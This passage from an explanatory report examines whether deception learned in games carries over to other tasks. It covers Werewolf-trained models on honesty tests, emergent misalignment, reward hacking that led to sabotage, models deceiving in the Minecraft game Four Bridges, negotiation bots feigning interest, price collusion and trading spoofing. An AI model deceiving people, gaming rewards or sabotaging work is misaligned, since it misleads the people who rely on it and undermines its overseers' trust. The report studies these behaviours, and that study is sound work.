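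Language models make this kind of copying easy. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), models kept a file of lessons from their own games, and DeepSeek-V3.1's file accumulated strategies for deceiving other players. The lessons are in ordinary language, so anyone can paste them into another model's prompt. The paper warns that the same process could in principle produce deceptive prompts for use outside games. Pluribus's bluffing frequencies, by contrast, would not help someone commit fraud.

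Copying can also help potential victims, as when Wongkamjan and colleagues reused part of Cicero to warn players about suspicious offers.

### Testing a Werewolf player as an assistant

The most direct test of whether a model itself carries deception out of a game comes from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, in two stages:

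1. The model imitated turns from 292 games that stronger language models had won.
2. It then played Werewolves, Undercover and Insider against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. In each of these games a hidden team tries to avoid detection. The model earned a reward for winning and a penalty for unreadable moves. Each update used 36 starting positions, played eight times each, and made the model's choices more likely if that playthrough went better than the other seven.

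Afterwards the researchers tested the model on AI-LieDar, a collection of dialogues in which an assistant has an incentive to conceal negative information.

| | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in the three training games | 33% | 57% | 81% | 86% |
| Wins in three other hidden-role games | 39% | 40% | 54% | 45% |
| Hidden player's speeches that accuse a known innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
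| Hidden player's speeches with a known falsehood (without Undercover) | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Assistant dialogues with an outright falsehood | 62% | 47% | – | 31% |
| Assistant dialogues with a partial lie | – | 27% | – | 45% |

A partial lie here means concealing or equivocating. The share of truthful dialogues did not change significantly between imitation and the end of training, staying at about a quarter if the three categories cover every dialogue.

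Learning to win these games did not make the model dishonest more often as an assistant, but it changed how the model was dishonest. In the games, the hidden player came to prefer accusations that other players could not refute from the record over claims they could check. In the assistant dialogues, the model moved from false statements to evasive ones. He and colleagues conclude that the same preference carried over. That is plausible, but imitation alone had already cut outright falsehoods from 62% to 47%, so the later drop may have continued a change that had little to do with deception.

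The model's skill at hiding did not carry over well to a new opponent. Its win rate on the hidden team rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma after 180 updates, but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training. The model had apparently learned what fooled Gemma in particular. Its play on the other team, which has to find the hidden players, improved by about the same amount against both opponents.

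Several features of the study make it a weak test of the most worrying possibility, that games turn an honest assistant into a dishonest one:

- The untrained model already told outright falsehoods in most of the dialogues, so there was limited room for its honesty to get worse.
- The model also learned to play the team that wins by sharing information and checking claims. That could have offset the effect of learning to deceive.
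- The dialogue results come from the model after 240 updates. By then it had overfitted to its training games and was doing worse in the others.
- The test used one small model and one collection of dialogues, and no comparison model had trained on a game without deception.

### What does carry over from self-play

Playing games can improve a language model's reasoning on other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, on a simple negotiation game, and on Kuhn Poker, a tiny version of poker in which good play includes bluffing. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same base model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%.

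To explain the gain, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 answers to math problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of answers. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of answers, presumably because fewer math problems require this.

The gains were much smaller in models that had already had more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model already trained on reasoning rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. Some of the larger gain in Qwen3-4B-Base may therefore come from learning to follow instructions and lay out an answer. Its results at Pig Dice, a game it had not trained on, also suggest this. The base model won 0.2% of its games, while a copy trained only on noughts and crosses won 97.6%, a gain too large to be plausibly explained by strategy learned from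 noughts and crosses.

One of the unfamiliar games was called Truth and Deception, and the model's win rate there against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. This looks like transfer of deceptive skill until one compares versions trained on a single game:

| Training game | Wins at Truth and Deception against Gemini | Against the other two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 79.9% | 48.7% |
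| Kuhn Poker | 81.6% | 45.4% |
| Simple negotiation | 82.8% | 55.8% |

Noughts and crosses has no hidden information and no communication between players, yet training on it produced almost all of the improvement. The version that had learned poker did worst against the other two. General competence explains these results better than skill at bluffing. Liu and colleagues report no test of honesty, so the study can't show whether the model became more inclined to deceive.

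### An experiment that could settle the question

Neither study trained an honest assistant to deceive in a game and then checked whether it stayed honest elsewhere. An adequate experiment would need to:

1. Start with a capable assistant that rarely lies in ordinary work.
2. Train one copy to win as a werewolf, another only as a villager, and a third on a cooperative game such as Hanabi. All three should get the same amount of training.
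3. Give the werewolf's training prompt in two versions, one that says bluffing is part of the game and one that doesn't mention it.
4. Test every copy on tasks with no connection to games, such as handling refunds or reporting on its own unfinished work, and check its statements against records.
5. Repeat some tests in the format of the training games, in case the model lies only when a conversation looks like one.

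If the werewolf copy lied more than the villager copy, learning to deceive would be the likely cause, since both would have played the same game.

The experiment would need about 1,050 dialogues for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of lying from 5% to 8%, at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need several training runs, because results can vary between runs. When He and colleagues repeated their main run, the second model won 38% of the unfamiliar games after 180 updates, compared with 54% for the first.

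### When narrow training spreads

Other experiments show that narrow training can sometimes change a model's behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) finished language models on computer code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

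*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) later extended the finding to dishonesty, reporting that models fine-tuned on misaligned examples went on to lie under pressure in high-stakes scenarios. Misaligned examples produced dishonest behaviour even when they made up only 1% of otherwise ordinary training data.

The effect is uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow training could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Where the damage appears therefore depends partly on what the model was like before training. The same Werewolf training could affect two assistants differently, and a few test questions might miss the areas where the effect is strongest.

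These results show that behaviour can spread from narrow training to unrelated tasks. They are weaker evidence that bluffing would spread, because bad code harms a user who wanted working code, while a werewolf's lie is a normal move in a game everyone has agreed to play.

### Why permission may matter

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that training changes which kind of character the model imitates. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to playing a dishonest character. An honest character would secretly write flawed code in 1% of cases and a dishonest one in 50%. Each instance of writing such code would then multiply the odds of the dishonest character by 50, so the first would raise the probability from 1% to about 34%. But honest and dishonest people both bluff when they play a werewolf. If they do so equally often, bluffing isn't evidence of dishonesty, and the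 probability stays at 1%.

Language models don't literally do this calculation, but two experiments fit the idea. Betley and colleagues changed the training requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Training on the same code then caused little or no misconduct on other tasks.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problems, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. When researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but showed much less of the other misconduct.

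On this evidence, training a model on bluffs in poker or Werewolf is probably less dangerous than training it on the same number of lies to customers. Developers could reduce the risk further by stating in every training prompt that bluffing is allowed only in that game.

Telling a model during training that it may deceive because it is playing a game may only tie the deception to similar prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, which then appears only in certain contexts. A model trained this way might be honest in ordinary tests but deceive a supplier when a prompt describes a negotiation as a game, or even just mentions players and scores.

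The other reason is that models sometimes deceive even when their instructions don't mention deception. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models competed through written bids. When the instructions allowed deception, the five models with published figures in the first round of tests deceived in 90% to 98% of cases. When the instructions did not mention it, the range was only slightly lower, at 84% to 94%. The models might have behaved differently if the instructions had forbidden deception.

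### Training to win an audience

A model can also learn to mislead without playing a game, if its task rewards deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models with about 8 billion parameters each to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, compared two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. The models then learned to write more like the winning message. In one version, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

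GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct before and after training. The table gives the results for the version with comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50%.

| Task | Misconduct | Model | Gain in points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
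| Elections | Disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou measured five kinds of misconduct under both versions of the training, and the rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The sales gains also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

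The percentages in the paper's abstract make the effect look larger than it is. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. The abstract also pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other version of the training.

It is not clear that the misleading messages won the extra votes and sales. With the simpler training, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 misleading pitches to 15 in a test of 1,024 products, while its sales gain was only 0.08 points. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. The training may have encouraged a vivid style that sometimes led to false claims, without specifically rewarding the claims.

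El and Zou tested each model on new examples of the task it had trained on. Their results therefore support the idea that similar incentives can produce deception in a new setting, but don't show that a model trained to sell products would lie about anything else.

### Four Bridges

Researchers can also study transfer in the opposite direction, by making a model more honest elsewhere and then seeing how it plays. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) did this with a game set in Minecraft. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food and one is a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents who share score 1 each, and larger groups score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone does.

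Honesty is better for the group but somewhat risky for the informed agent. If it keeps quiet and each agent takes a different room, it scores 2 and the group scores 5 in total. If it warns the others and they all go to the three food rooms, the group can score 6, but two agents have to share a room. The informed agent can still score 2 if it claims a room for itself, but it averages only 1.5 if chance decides who shares.

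Eight leading models each played 49 games as the informed agent. Nobody told them to deceive, but all of them did, on average in 73% of games. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest rate, 6%, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived in every game.

These figures depend on a broad definition of deception, which includes staying silent while another agent heads for the death room, as Grok mostly did. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent, which is worse than silence and fits Park and colleagues' definition because it encourages a false belief that the room is safe. Only one of the 392 games was classified as involving an outright lie, meaning a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge.

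The instructions also encouraged secrecy by telling every agent to maximise its score and telling the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take deception less seriously when it believes it is playing a game. They still expect the results to matter in real use, where agents also have goals and private information.

The models' behaviour seems to have depended heavily on the situation. When the researchers added a sentence to the instructions telling all four agents that one of them knew the location of the death room, deception dropped sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to zero and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. If one sentence can change the rate this much, a model's rate in the original game is a poor guide to how often it would deceive in other tasks.

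### Can honesty carry over into a game?

Casey and colleagues then tried two methods of making Qwen3.6-27B more honest. Both methods came from earlier work on how truthfully models report on themselves, and neither involved this game. Another model played the three uninformed agents.

The first method, activation steering, shifts the model's internal activity while it writes towards the pattern found in honest answers, by an adjustable amount. The second, CATCH, fine-tunes the model to make honest answers more likely and dishonest ones less likely. During this training, the researchers perturb the inputs so that the change is harder to undo.

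| Intervention | Informed agent deceives | Another agent enters the death room | Informed agent gets a food room alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Steering, strength 0 | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Steering, strength 12 | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Steering, strength 24 | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Steering, strength 36 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| CATCH | 6% | 22% | 37% |

(Strength 0 still moves the activity to the average for honest answers, so it isn't the same as no steering.)

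This is the best evidence that a general tendency towards honesty can carry over between very different tasks. It also suggests a reason to worry about games: if a model uses some of the same internal mechanisms to be honest in a self-report and in Minecraft, training that disrupts them in a game could affect its self-reports too. But transfer from a game may be harder, because the researchers developed both methods specifically to change honesty, while a model that learns Werewolf can improve by changing only how it plays Werewolf.

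The result comes from one model and 49 games per row of the table. Even where no deception occurred in 49 games, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Tommaso Tosato, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the papers that introduced both methods, so an independent test would be valuable.

The informed agent got a food room to itself much less often when it was honest, partly because the other agents could respond more quickly and sometimes took the safe rooms first. An honest message was not always enough to save the others. The CATCH model disclosed the death room in 94% of games, but its warnings were short, and 37% of the agents expressed doubt about them. The strongly steered model gave longer warnings, which only 4% doubted.

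### Training dialogue models to deceive less

Reinforcement learning can reduce deception directly if the reward penalises it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had a model play a seller who tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. Another language model estimated what the buyer believed about the house's features before and after the conversation. The researchers' measure, belief misalignment, is

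(distance from the truth afterwards − distance from the truth before) / number of the seller's messages

Suppose the house has no garage, and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If the seller convinces the buyer that there is a garage, the buyer's belief moves 0.5 further from the truth, even if everything the seller says is literally accurate. The measure therefore detects misleading hints that a count of false statements would miss. Its correlation with human ratings of deception was 0.79, higher than that of the four other measures tested.

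Penalising belief misalignment in training reduced the score to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard instruction-tuned model of the same size, trained to follow requests helpfully and safely, scored 0.49. The seller trained with the penalty also earned less reward for the task itself, 0.40 compared with 0.53, a drop of about a quarter. The researchers describe this as no significant sacrifice, though a company that pays for sales might consider it significant.

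Abdulhai and colleagues tested the trained seller only on new conversations about houses, so the result doesn't show that it would be more honest elsewhere. Their comparison of ordinary models gives a reason to doubt that it would. Instruction tuning reduced the 8-billion-parameter Llama's belief misalignment from 0.44 to 0.13 when it gave nutrition advice, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.49 when it sold houses. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the house-selling score rose from 0.20 to 0.67. Instruction tuning was associated with more honesty when accurate information served the goal, and less when a misleading answer could help make the sale.

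## Do narrow systems in real use learn similar strategies?

Pluribus can't use its bluffing in other tasks, but a new program may learn something similar if its task rewards doing so. Negotiators, shops, share traders and fighter pilots face rivals who adapt, and some of them can benefit from hiding what they know. In laboratories and simulations, programs for these tasks have learned to feign interest, keep prices high, mislead other traders and attack head-on. There is much less evidence from real markets, and the best of it concerns petrol prices, where the software appears to have harmed customers without deceiving anyone.

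### Negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs to bargain in English over a small collection of books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, and the whole collection was worth 10 points to each side. An item could be worthless to one side but not to both. Each side scored the value of what it received, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree.

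The researchers built the strongest version in three steps:

1. A neural network learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between paid online workers.
2. The network then negotiated with a fixed copy of itself, and messages that led to higher scores became more likely. Further practice on the human dialogues kept its English from drifting.
3. Before sending a message, the program wrote 10 candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the highest expected score.

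The people in the training data were generally honest, so a program that only imitated them would rarely mislead anyone. But a deceptive message can have a high expected score, as Lewis and colleagues point out, and the search in the third step then favours it. AlphaGo's search similarly selected a move to which its human-trained network had assigned a very low probability.

The researchers found many cases where their programs showed interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a "compromise". In the example they print, two hats were worth 5 points each to the program, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. The program first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it replied with a message that it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person accepted, which gave the program 10 points and the person 6. Giving up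 the books looked like a concession but did not lower the program's score.

This nearly meets the intent-based definition of deception. The program's inputs showed that the books were worthless to it, and it chose its messages by simulating how the other side would respond. However, asking for a worthless item carried no penalty, so the program may have included the books only because it had no reason to leave them out. It might also have got the same deal by asking for the hats at the start. Lewis and colleagues don't count such cases or measure how much the pretence added to the score. The person in the example wasn't entirely candid either, saying that the ball would not give them anything when it was worth 2 points to them.

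People who negotiated with the programs believed that they were dealing with other people. The average scores below count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Program | Program's score | Person's score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With simulated conversations | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

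The program with both additions outscored its human partners but scored slightly less than the program that only imitated people. It averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal and failed to reach one in 43% of negotiations. Against the imitation program, it had reached a deal in 94% of negotiations and averaged 8.3 points. Its practice partner gave in more easily than people do. When the program kept rephrasing the same demand, people often preferred to leave with nothing, which limited what it could gain from hard bargaining.

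Companies now use software to negotiate with real suppliers. Walmart, for example, has used Pactum's software to negotiate discounts and payment terms. Records of these deals can show how much money the software saved, but not whether it misrepresented what the buyer wanted. There doesn't appear to be an established case of such a system learning to feign interest. The closest recent evidence is the invented quotes in Andon Labs' vending tests, but those tests used general-purpose models and simulated suppliers.

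### How a threat can keep prices high

Two shops sell similar goods. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 per period. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 in that period, but then a price war follows and each earns 6 per period.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a shop cares about the future. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next period's profit compared with this period's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now. The two choices are then worth:

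- **Keeping the price high:** 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)
- **Undercutting:** 16 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting when 10 ≥ 16(1 − δ) + 6δ, which gives δ ≥ 0.6. Undercutting earns the shop 6 more now but 4 less in every later period, so a patient enough shop keeps its price high.

This calculation assumes that the price war never ends. A one-period war could not deter anyone, because it costs at most 4 and undercutting gains 6. A two-period war is enough if 4δ + 4δ² ≥ 6, which requires δ to be at least about 0.82. Whether or not the war ends, the shops don't have to talk to each other, and each only has to expect the other to respond.

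### Programs that learned to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether pricing programs could learn this without instruction. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates of the total profit from each action in each situation. In the main experiment, two programs repeatedly chose from 15 prices at the same time. Each remembered only the last pair of prices, so there were 225 possible situations.

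After every period, a program moved one entry in its table towards the profit it had just made plus 0.95 times the best value listed for the new situation. The 0.95 is the weight on the next period. The programs started with random prices and gradually experimented less.

Once the programs' strategies had settled, they earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made above the competitive level, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. With the settings that the researchers examined most closely, the figure was 85% for two firms, 64% for three and 56% for four.

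The researchers then forced one of two programs to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and both gradually returned to their old prices, usually after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it. When the researchers removed the programs' memory or made them ignore the future, most of the extra profit disappeared. A threat of punishment can't work under either condition, so this result supported the researchers' view that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

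Calvano and colleagues never observed a permanent price war like the one in the example above. They suggest this is because programs that experiment at random would soon set one off by accident and get stuck in it.

### Did they learn to punish, or only fail to undercut?

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes economists' distinction between "genuine" and "spurious" collusion. Collusion is genuine when rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious when the programs fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Customers pay the same either way, but only genuine collusion would show that the programs had learned a strategy for controlling a rival.

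Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They found similarly high prices and the same price war after a forced cut. They then stopped the programs from learning any further and tested what each had learned:

- **A forced price rise.** They made one program raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the other program cut its price, just as it did after a forced cut.
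- **An opponent that really punishes.** This opponent charged a high price until someone undercut it and then charged a low one for ever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it.
- **A new partner.** They matched programs that had trained in different pairs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13.
- **The best possible reply.** They calculated the most profitable response to each program's fixed strategy. It raised profits by 17.5% on average, even though a one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

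The last test helps explain why two teams interpreted the same price war differently. A program doesn't profit from cutting its price once and then returning to its usual strategy. It could often profit from a longer plan that accounts for its partner's reactions, but the programs had stopped experimenting before they found one. KataGo's weakness with rings of stones also went unnoticed until researchers trained an attacker against a fixed copy of it.

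Calvano and colleagues had considered whether the programs were just drifting back to a resting point. Their main argument against this was that, after a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices even further. They thought this made sense as a punishment but would be strange for a system that was only settling down. They also found that in 92% of sessions the programs returned to their usual prices from any starting point, and took this as a sign of robust cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same thing in 89% of their pairs but drew the opposite conclusion. If the programs return to high prices whatever happens, their return is little evidence of why they left those prices. Even with tables filled with random numbers, prices returned in 70% of trials, although this took nearly three times as long.

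The later study is more convincing, mainly because of the profitable plans it found. A genuine punishment rule might respond to a price rise as well as a cut, so a response to a rise is weak evidence on its own. But if a plan can still gain 17.5%, the threat of punishment is not a successful deterrent. The size of the gain is less certain, because it fell to 10.4% when the researchers trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had.

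Prices can also rise without threats. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) analyses much simpler programs, which estimate demand and then set the price that looks best. Several such programs in one market can end up charging high prices even if they experiment independently, because their prices become correlated as they learn.

### From simulated shops to petrol stations

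Several things make the simulated result hard to reproduce in a real market. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its price every hour would need 97 years, although prices began to rise much earlier. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that allowing more prices also weakened coordination, with the average on their scale falling from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.23 with 200.

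A firm could avoid the long wait by training its program in a simulation, but the program would then meet rivals it had never played. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, mentions work in which collusion broke down when programs moved from training to the market. It also finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing. Programs that keep learning after meeting a new rival can partly restore their high prices, but in Calvano and colleagues' simulations this took tens of thousands of periods.

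The main field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected stations' margins, the difference between their prices and their costs. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they had to infer it. Two of the researchers explain the method in a shorter article with the same main title (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The team looked for sudden changes in four features of a station's pricing:

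- how many times a day it changed its prices
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

They classified a station as a user if at least two of these features changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes happened in mid-2017, when the software was becoming available.

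Comparing users with other stations could still be misleading, since a station might buy the software at a time when its margins were about to rise anyway. The researchers therefore used the rate of adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt. On this basis, the software raised margins by about 15%. (An early working paper by Assad and the same team put the increase at 9%.)

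The pattern across markets suggests that the software weakened competition. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in similar places where none had. If the software raised margins by helping stations understand their customers better, a station should have benefited whether or not its neighbours used it.

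It is less clear how the software did this. In markets where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. This looks more like targeted punishment than the behaviour of the simulated programs, which reacted to both rises and cuts. It could also be ordinary price matching. The software companies reveal little about their algorithms, and stations in the same town may have bought the same product, which could coordinate their prices directly. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

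The German study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can raise margins in a real market, but weaker evidence that the programs discovered how to do so by trial and error. Margins in small markets did not rise if even one station had not adopted the software, so the strongest limit on harm seen in the data is the presence of a competitor without it.

### Trading

Stock traders can see an order book, which lists other traders' offers to buy and sell. *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) explains how a trader can abuse it through spoofing, which is illegal. A trader who wants to buy shares first posts a large order to sell. Other traders take this as a sign that the price is about to fall and lower their own prices. The spoofer then cancels the order and buys at the lower price.

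Spoofing is a kind of bluff, because the false order looks the same as one from someone who really has many shares to sell.

A program rewarded for trading profits could learn spoofing, which means placing false orders to mislead other traders, if those traders react to the order book. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), Byrd first checked that spoofing worked in a simulated market with 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and 10 fast ones who used it to predict prices. Over 1,160 simulated trading days, a programmed spoofing strategy harmed the fast traders, and larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit. According to *TradeGauntlet* (2026), Byrd later trained a program that discovered spoofing through reinforcement learning, together with a detector that discouraged it. *TradeGauntlet* also notes that Wang and Wellman have modelled how manipulators and detectors adapt to each other.

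The more other traders rely on the order book, the more powerful spoofing is. A market can reduce the harm by hiding part of the book, one of the studied remedies that *TradeGauntlet* lists. The threat of a fine also changes which strategies are profitable, but a learning program will respond only if its reward includes the fine.

#### Collusion without false orders

Traders can also make money together without misleading anyone about their orders. Suppose several traders know that a share is worth more than its current price. If they all buy aggressively, the price jumps and their profits vanish. If they all buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and each earns more. But any one of them could gain by buying faster than the rest, so they face a problem similar to that of the two shops.

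Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put reinforcement-learning programs into a simulated market of this kind. The programs sustained higher profits than competition would allow, without agreement, communication or intent. The researchers identify two ways this happened. In the first, the programs traded cautiously until the price suggested that another program had traded aggressively, and then did the same. This worked when there was little random trading, since random trades make price movements harder to interpret. In the second, the programs gave up on some strategies too early. A program that tries aggressive trading, has bad luck and never tries it again will keep trading cautiously even if its rivals don't threaten to retaliate.

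The two mechanisms correspond to genuine and spurious collusion in the pricing debate. Both make the market less efficient, because prices take longer to reflect what informed traders know.

Dou and colleagues make clear that their evidence comes from a theoretical model and simulations. There doesn't appear to be an established case of a trading program in real markets learning by itself to spoof or collude. Courts have convicted traders who used software to spoof, but in those cases people had chosen the strategy. Finding a learned case would be difficult because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. Investigators would probably need the program's training records as well as its trades.

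### Air combat

In 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other at close range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's program, which came second.

The simulator did not model individual bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, 2 degrees wide, in front of its nose. The damage per second was

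(3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

This gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, which could also happen if it flew below 1,000 feet. A fight with no winner after five minutes was a draw.

Lockheed's program combined three policies, and a fourth chose among them 10 times a second. One of the three earned rewards for getting behind the opponent, the position that fighter pilots traditionally seek. The other two earned rewards mainly for pointing at the opponent at a suitable distance and for staying out of its line of fire. Because their reward did not depend on which way the opponent was facing, they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

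Lockheed's program lost the final to Heron Systems' program, which was also known for head-on gun attacks. In a separate match afterwards, Lockheed's program beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, partly through aggressive shots from the front and side.

In a real aircraft, attacking head-on is extremely dangerous. Two fighters flying towards each other at 400 knots (about 740 km/h) close from 3,000 feet to 500 in under two seconds, and then have less than half a second to avoid a collision. Pope and colleagues' description of the scoring includes no penalty for a collision, and the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position and speed, which real sensors can't provide. US Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks in practice fights because of the collision risk. The human pilots had therefore spent their careers practising dogfights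 without a tactic that was safe in the programs' training.

The attacks were surprising to watch, but Lockheed's developers had reason to expect them because their reward did not account for the opponent's direction. The attacks were also not deceptive, since an aircraft that points its nose at an opponent is doing what it appears to be doing.

The Trials were a first step towards flights with full-size aircraft in the same DARPA programme. In 2023 learned programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. These flights had to respect the safety rules for human training, so winning in the simulator was no longer enough to make a tactic acceptable. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take control, but did not need to during the dogfights. The flights show that developers can restrict a dangerous tactic once they know about it, but they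 are weaker evidence about tactics that nobody has thought to forbid.

### Which of these strategies deceive anyone?

One way to tell whether a strategy depends on a false belief is to ask what would happen if everyone affected understood the strategy. If it does depend on one, it should stop working, or at least work much less well.

| Strategy | If others understood it | Deceptive? | Best evidence |
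|---|---|---|---|
| Feigning interest in worthless items | The concession would be worth nothing | Yes | Laboratory, with people |
| Spoofing | Traders would ignore the false orders | Yes | Simulation |
| Keeping prices high | It would work as well or better | No | Field data on margins, simulation of the strategy |
| Trading cautiously together | It would work as well or better | No | Simulation |
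| Attacking head-on | It would still do damage | No | Simulation, with a human pilot |

A threat to start a price war works best when the competitor knows about it. Customers may wrongly assume that they are paying a competitive price, but the pricing program doesn't send them a false signal. Cautious traders do hide what they know, but this is denial rather than deception in the narrower sense, like moving an army through the fog of war in StarCraft II.

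Traders who knew how often large orders were false could allow for it, as poker players allow for bluffs. But the law forbids spoofing, and traders rely on that when they read the order book. A program that learned to spoof would therefore wrong them in a way that Pluribus did not wrong its opponents.

No program in real use has been shown to learn either of the two deceptive strategies, but this is only weak evidence that deployed systems don't use them. Researchers could study German petrol prices without the companies' help because the prices are public. But to detect feigned interest, they would need both a negotiator's messages and its private valuations, and companies have little reason to publish either.

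## Should narrow strategic systems be treated as safe by default?

Regulators have to decide how to treat narrow strategic systems without waiting for better evidence from real use. One prominent proposal would give them lighter rules because they are narrow. Game-playing agents are a useful test of that proposal because several are narrow, superhuman and able to bluff.

### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is strong in three properties at once:

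- **Autonomy:** it carries out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight.
- **Generality:** it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not trained for.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

He thinks a system with all three could replace people wholesale and escape their control. A narrow system lacks generality. He writes that such a system may produce unpredictable results within a predictable scope: a top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it only plays chess.

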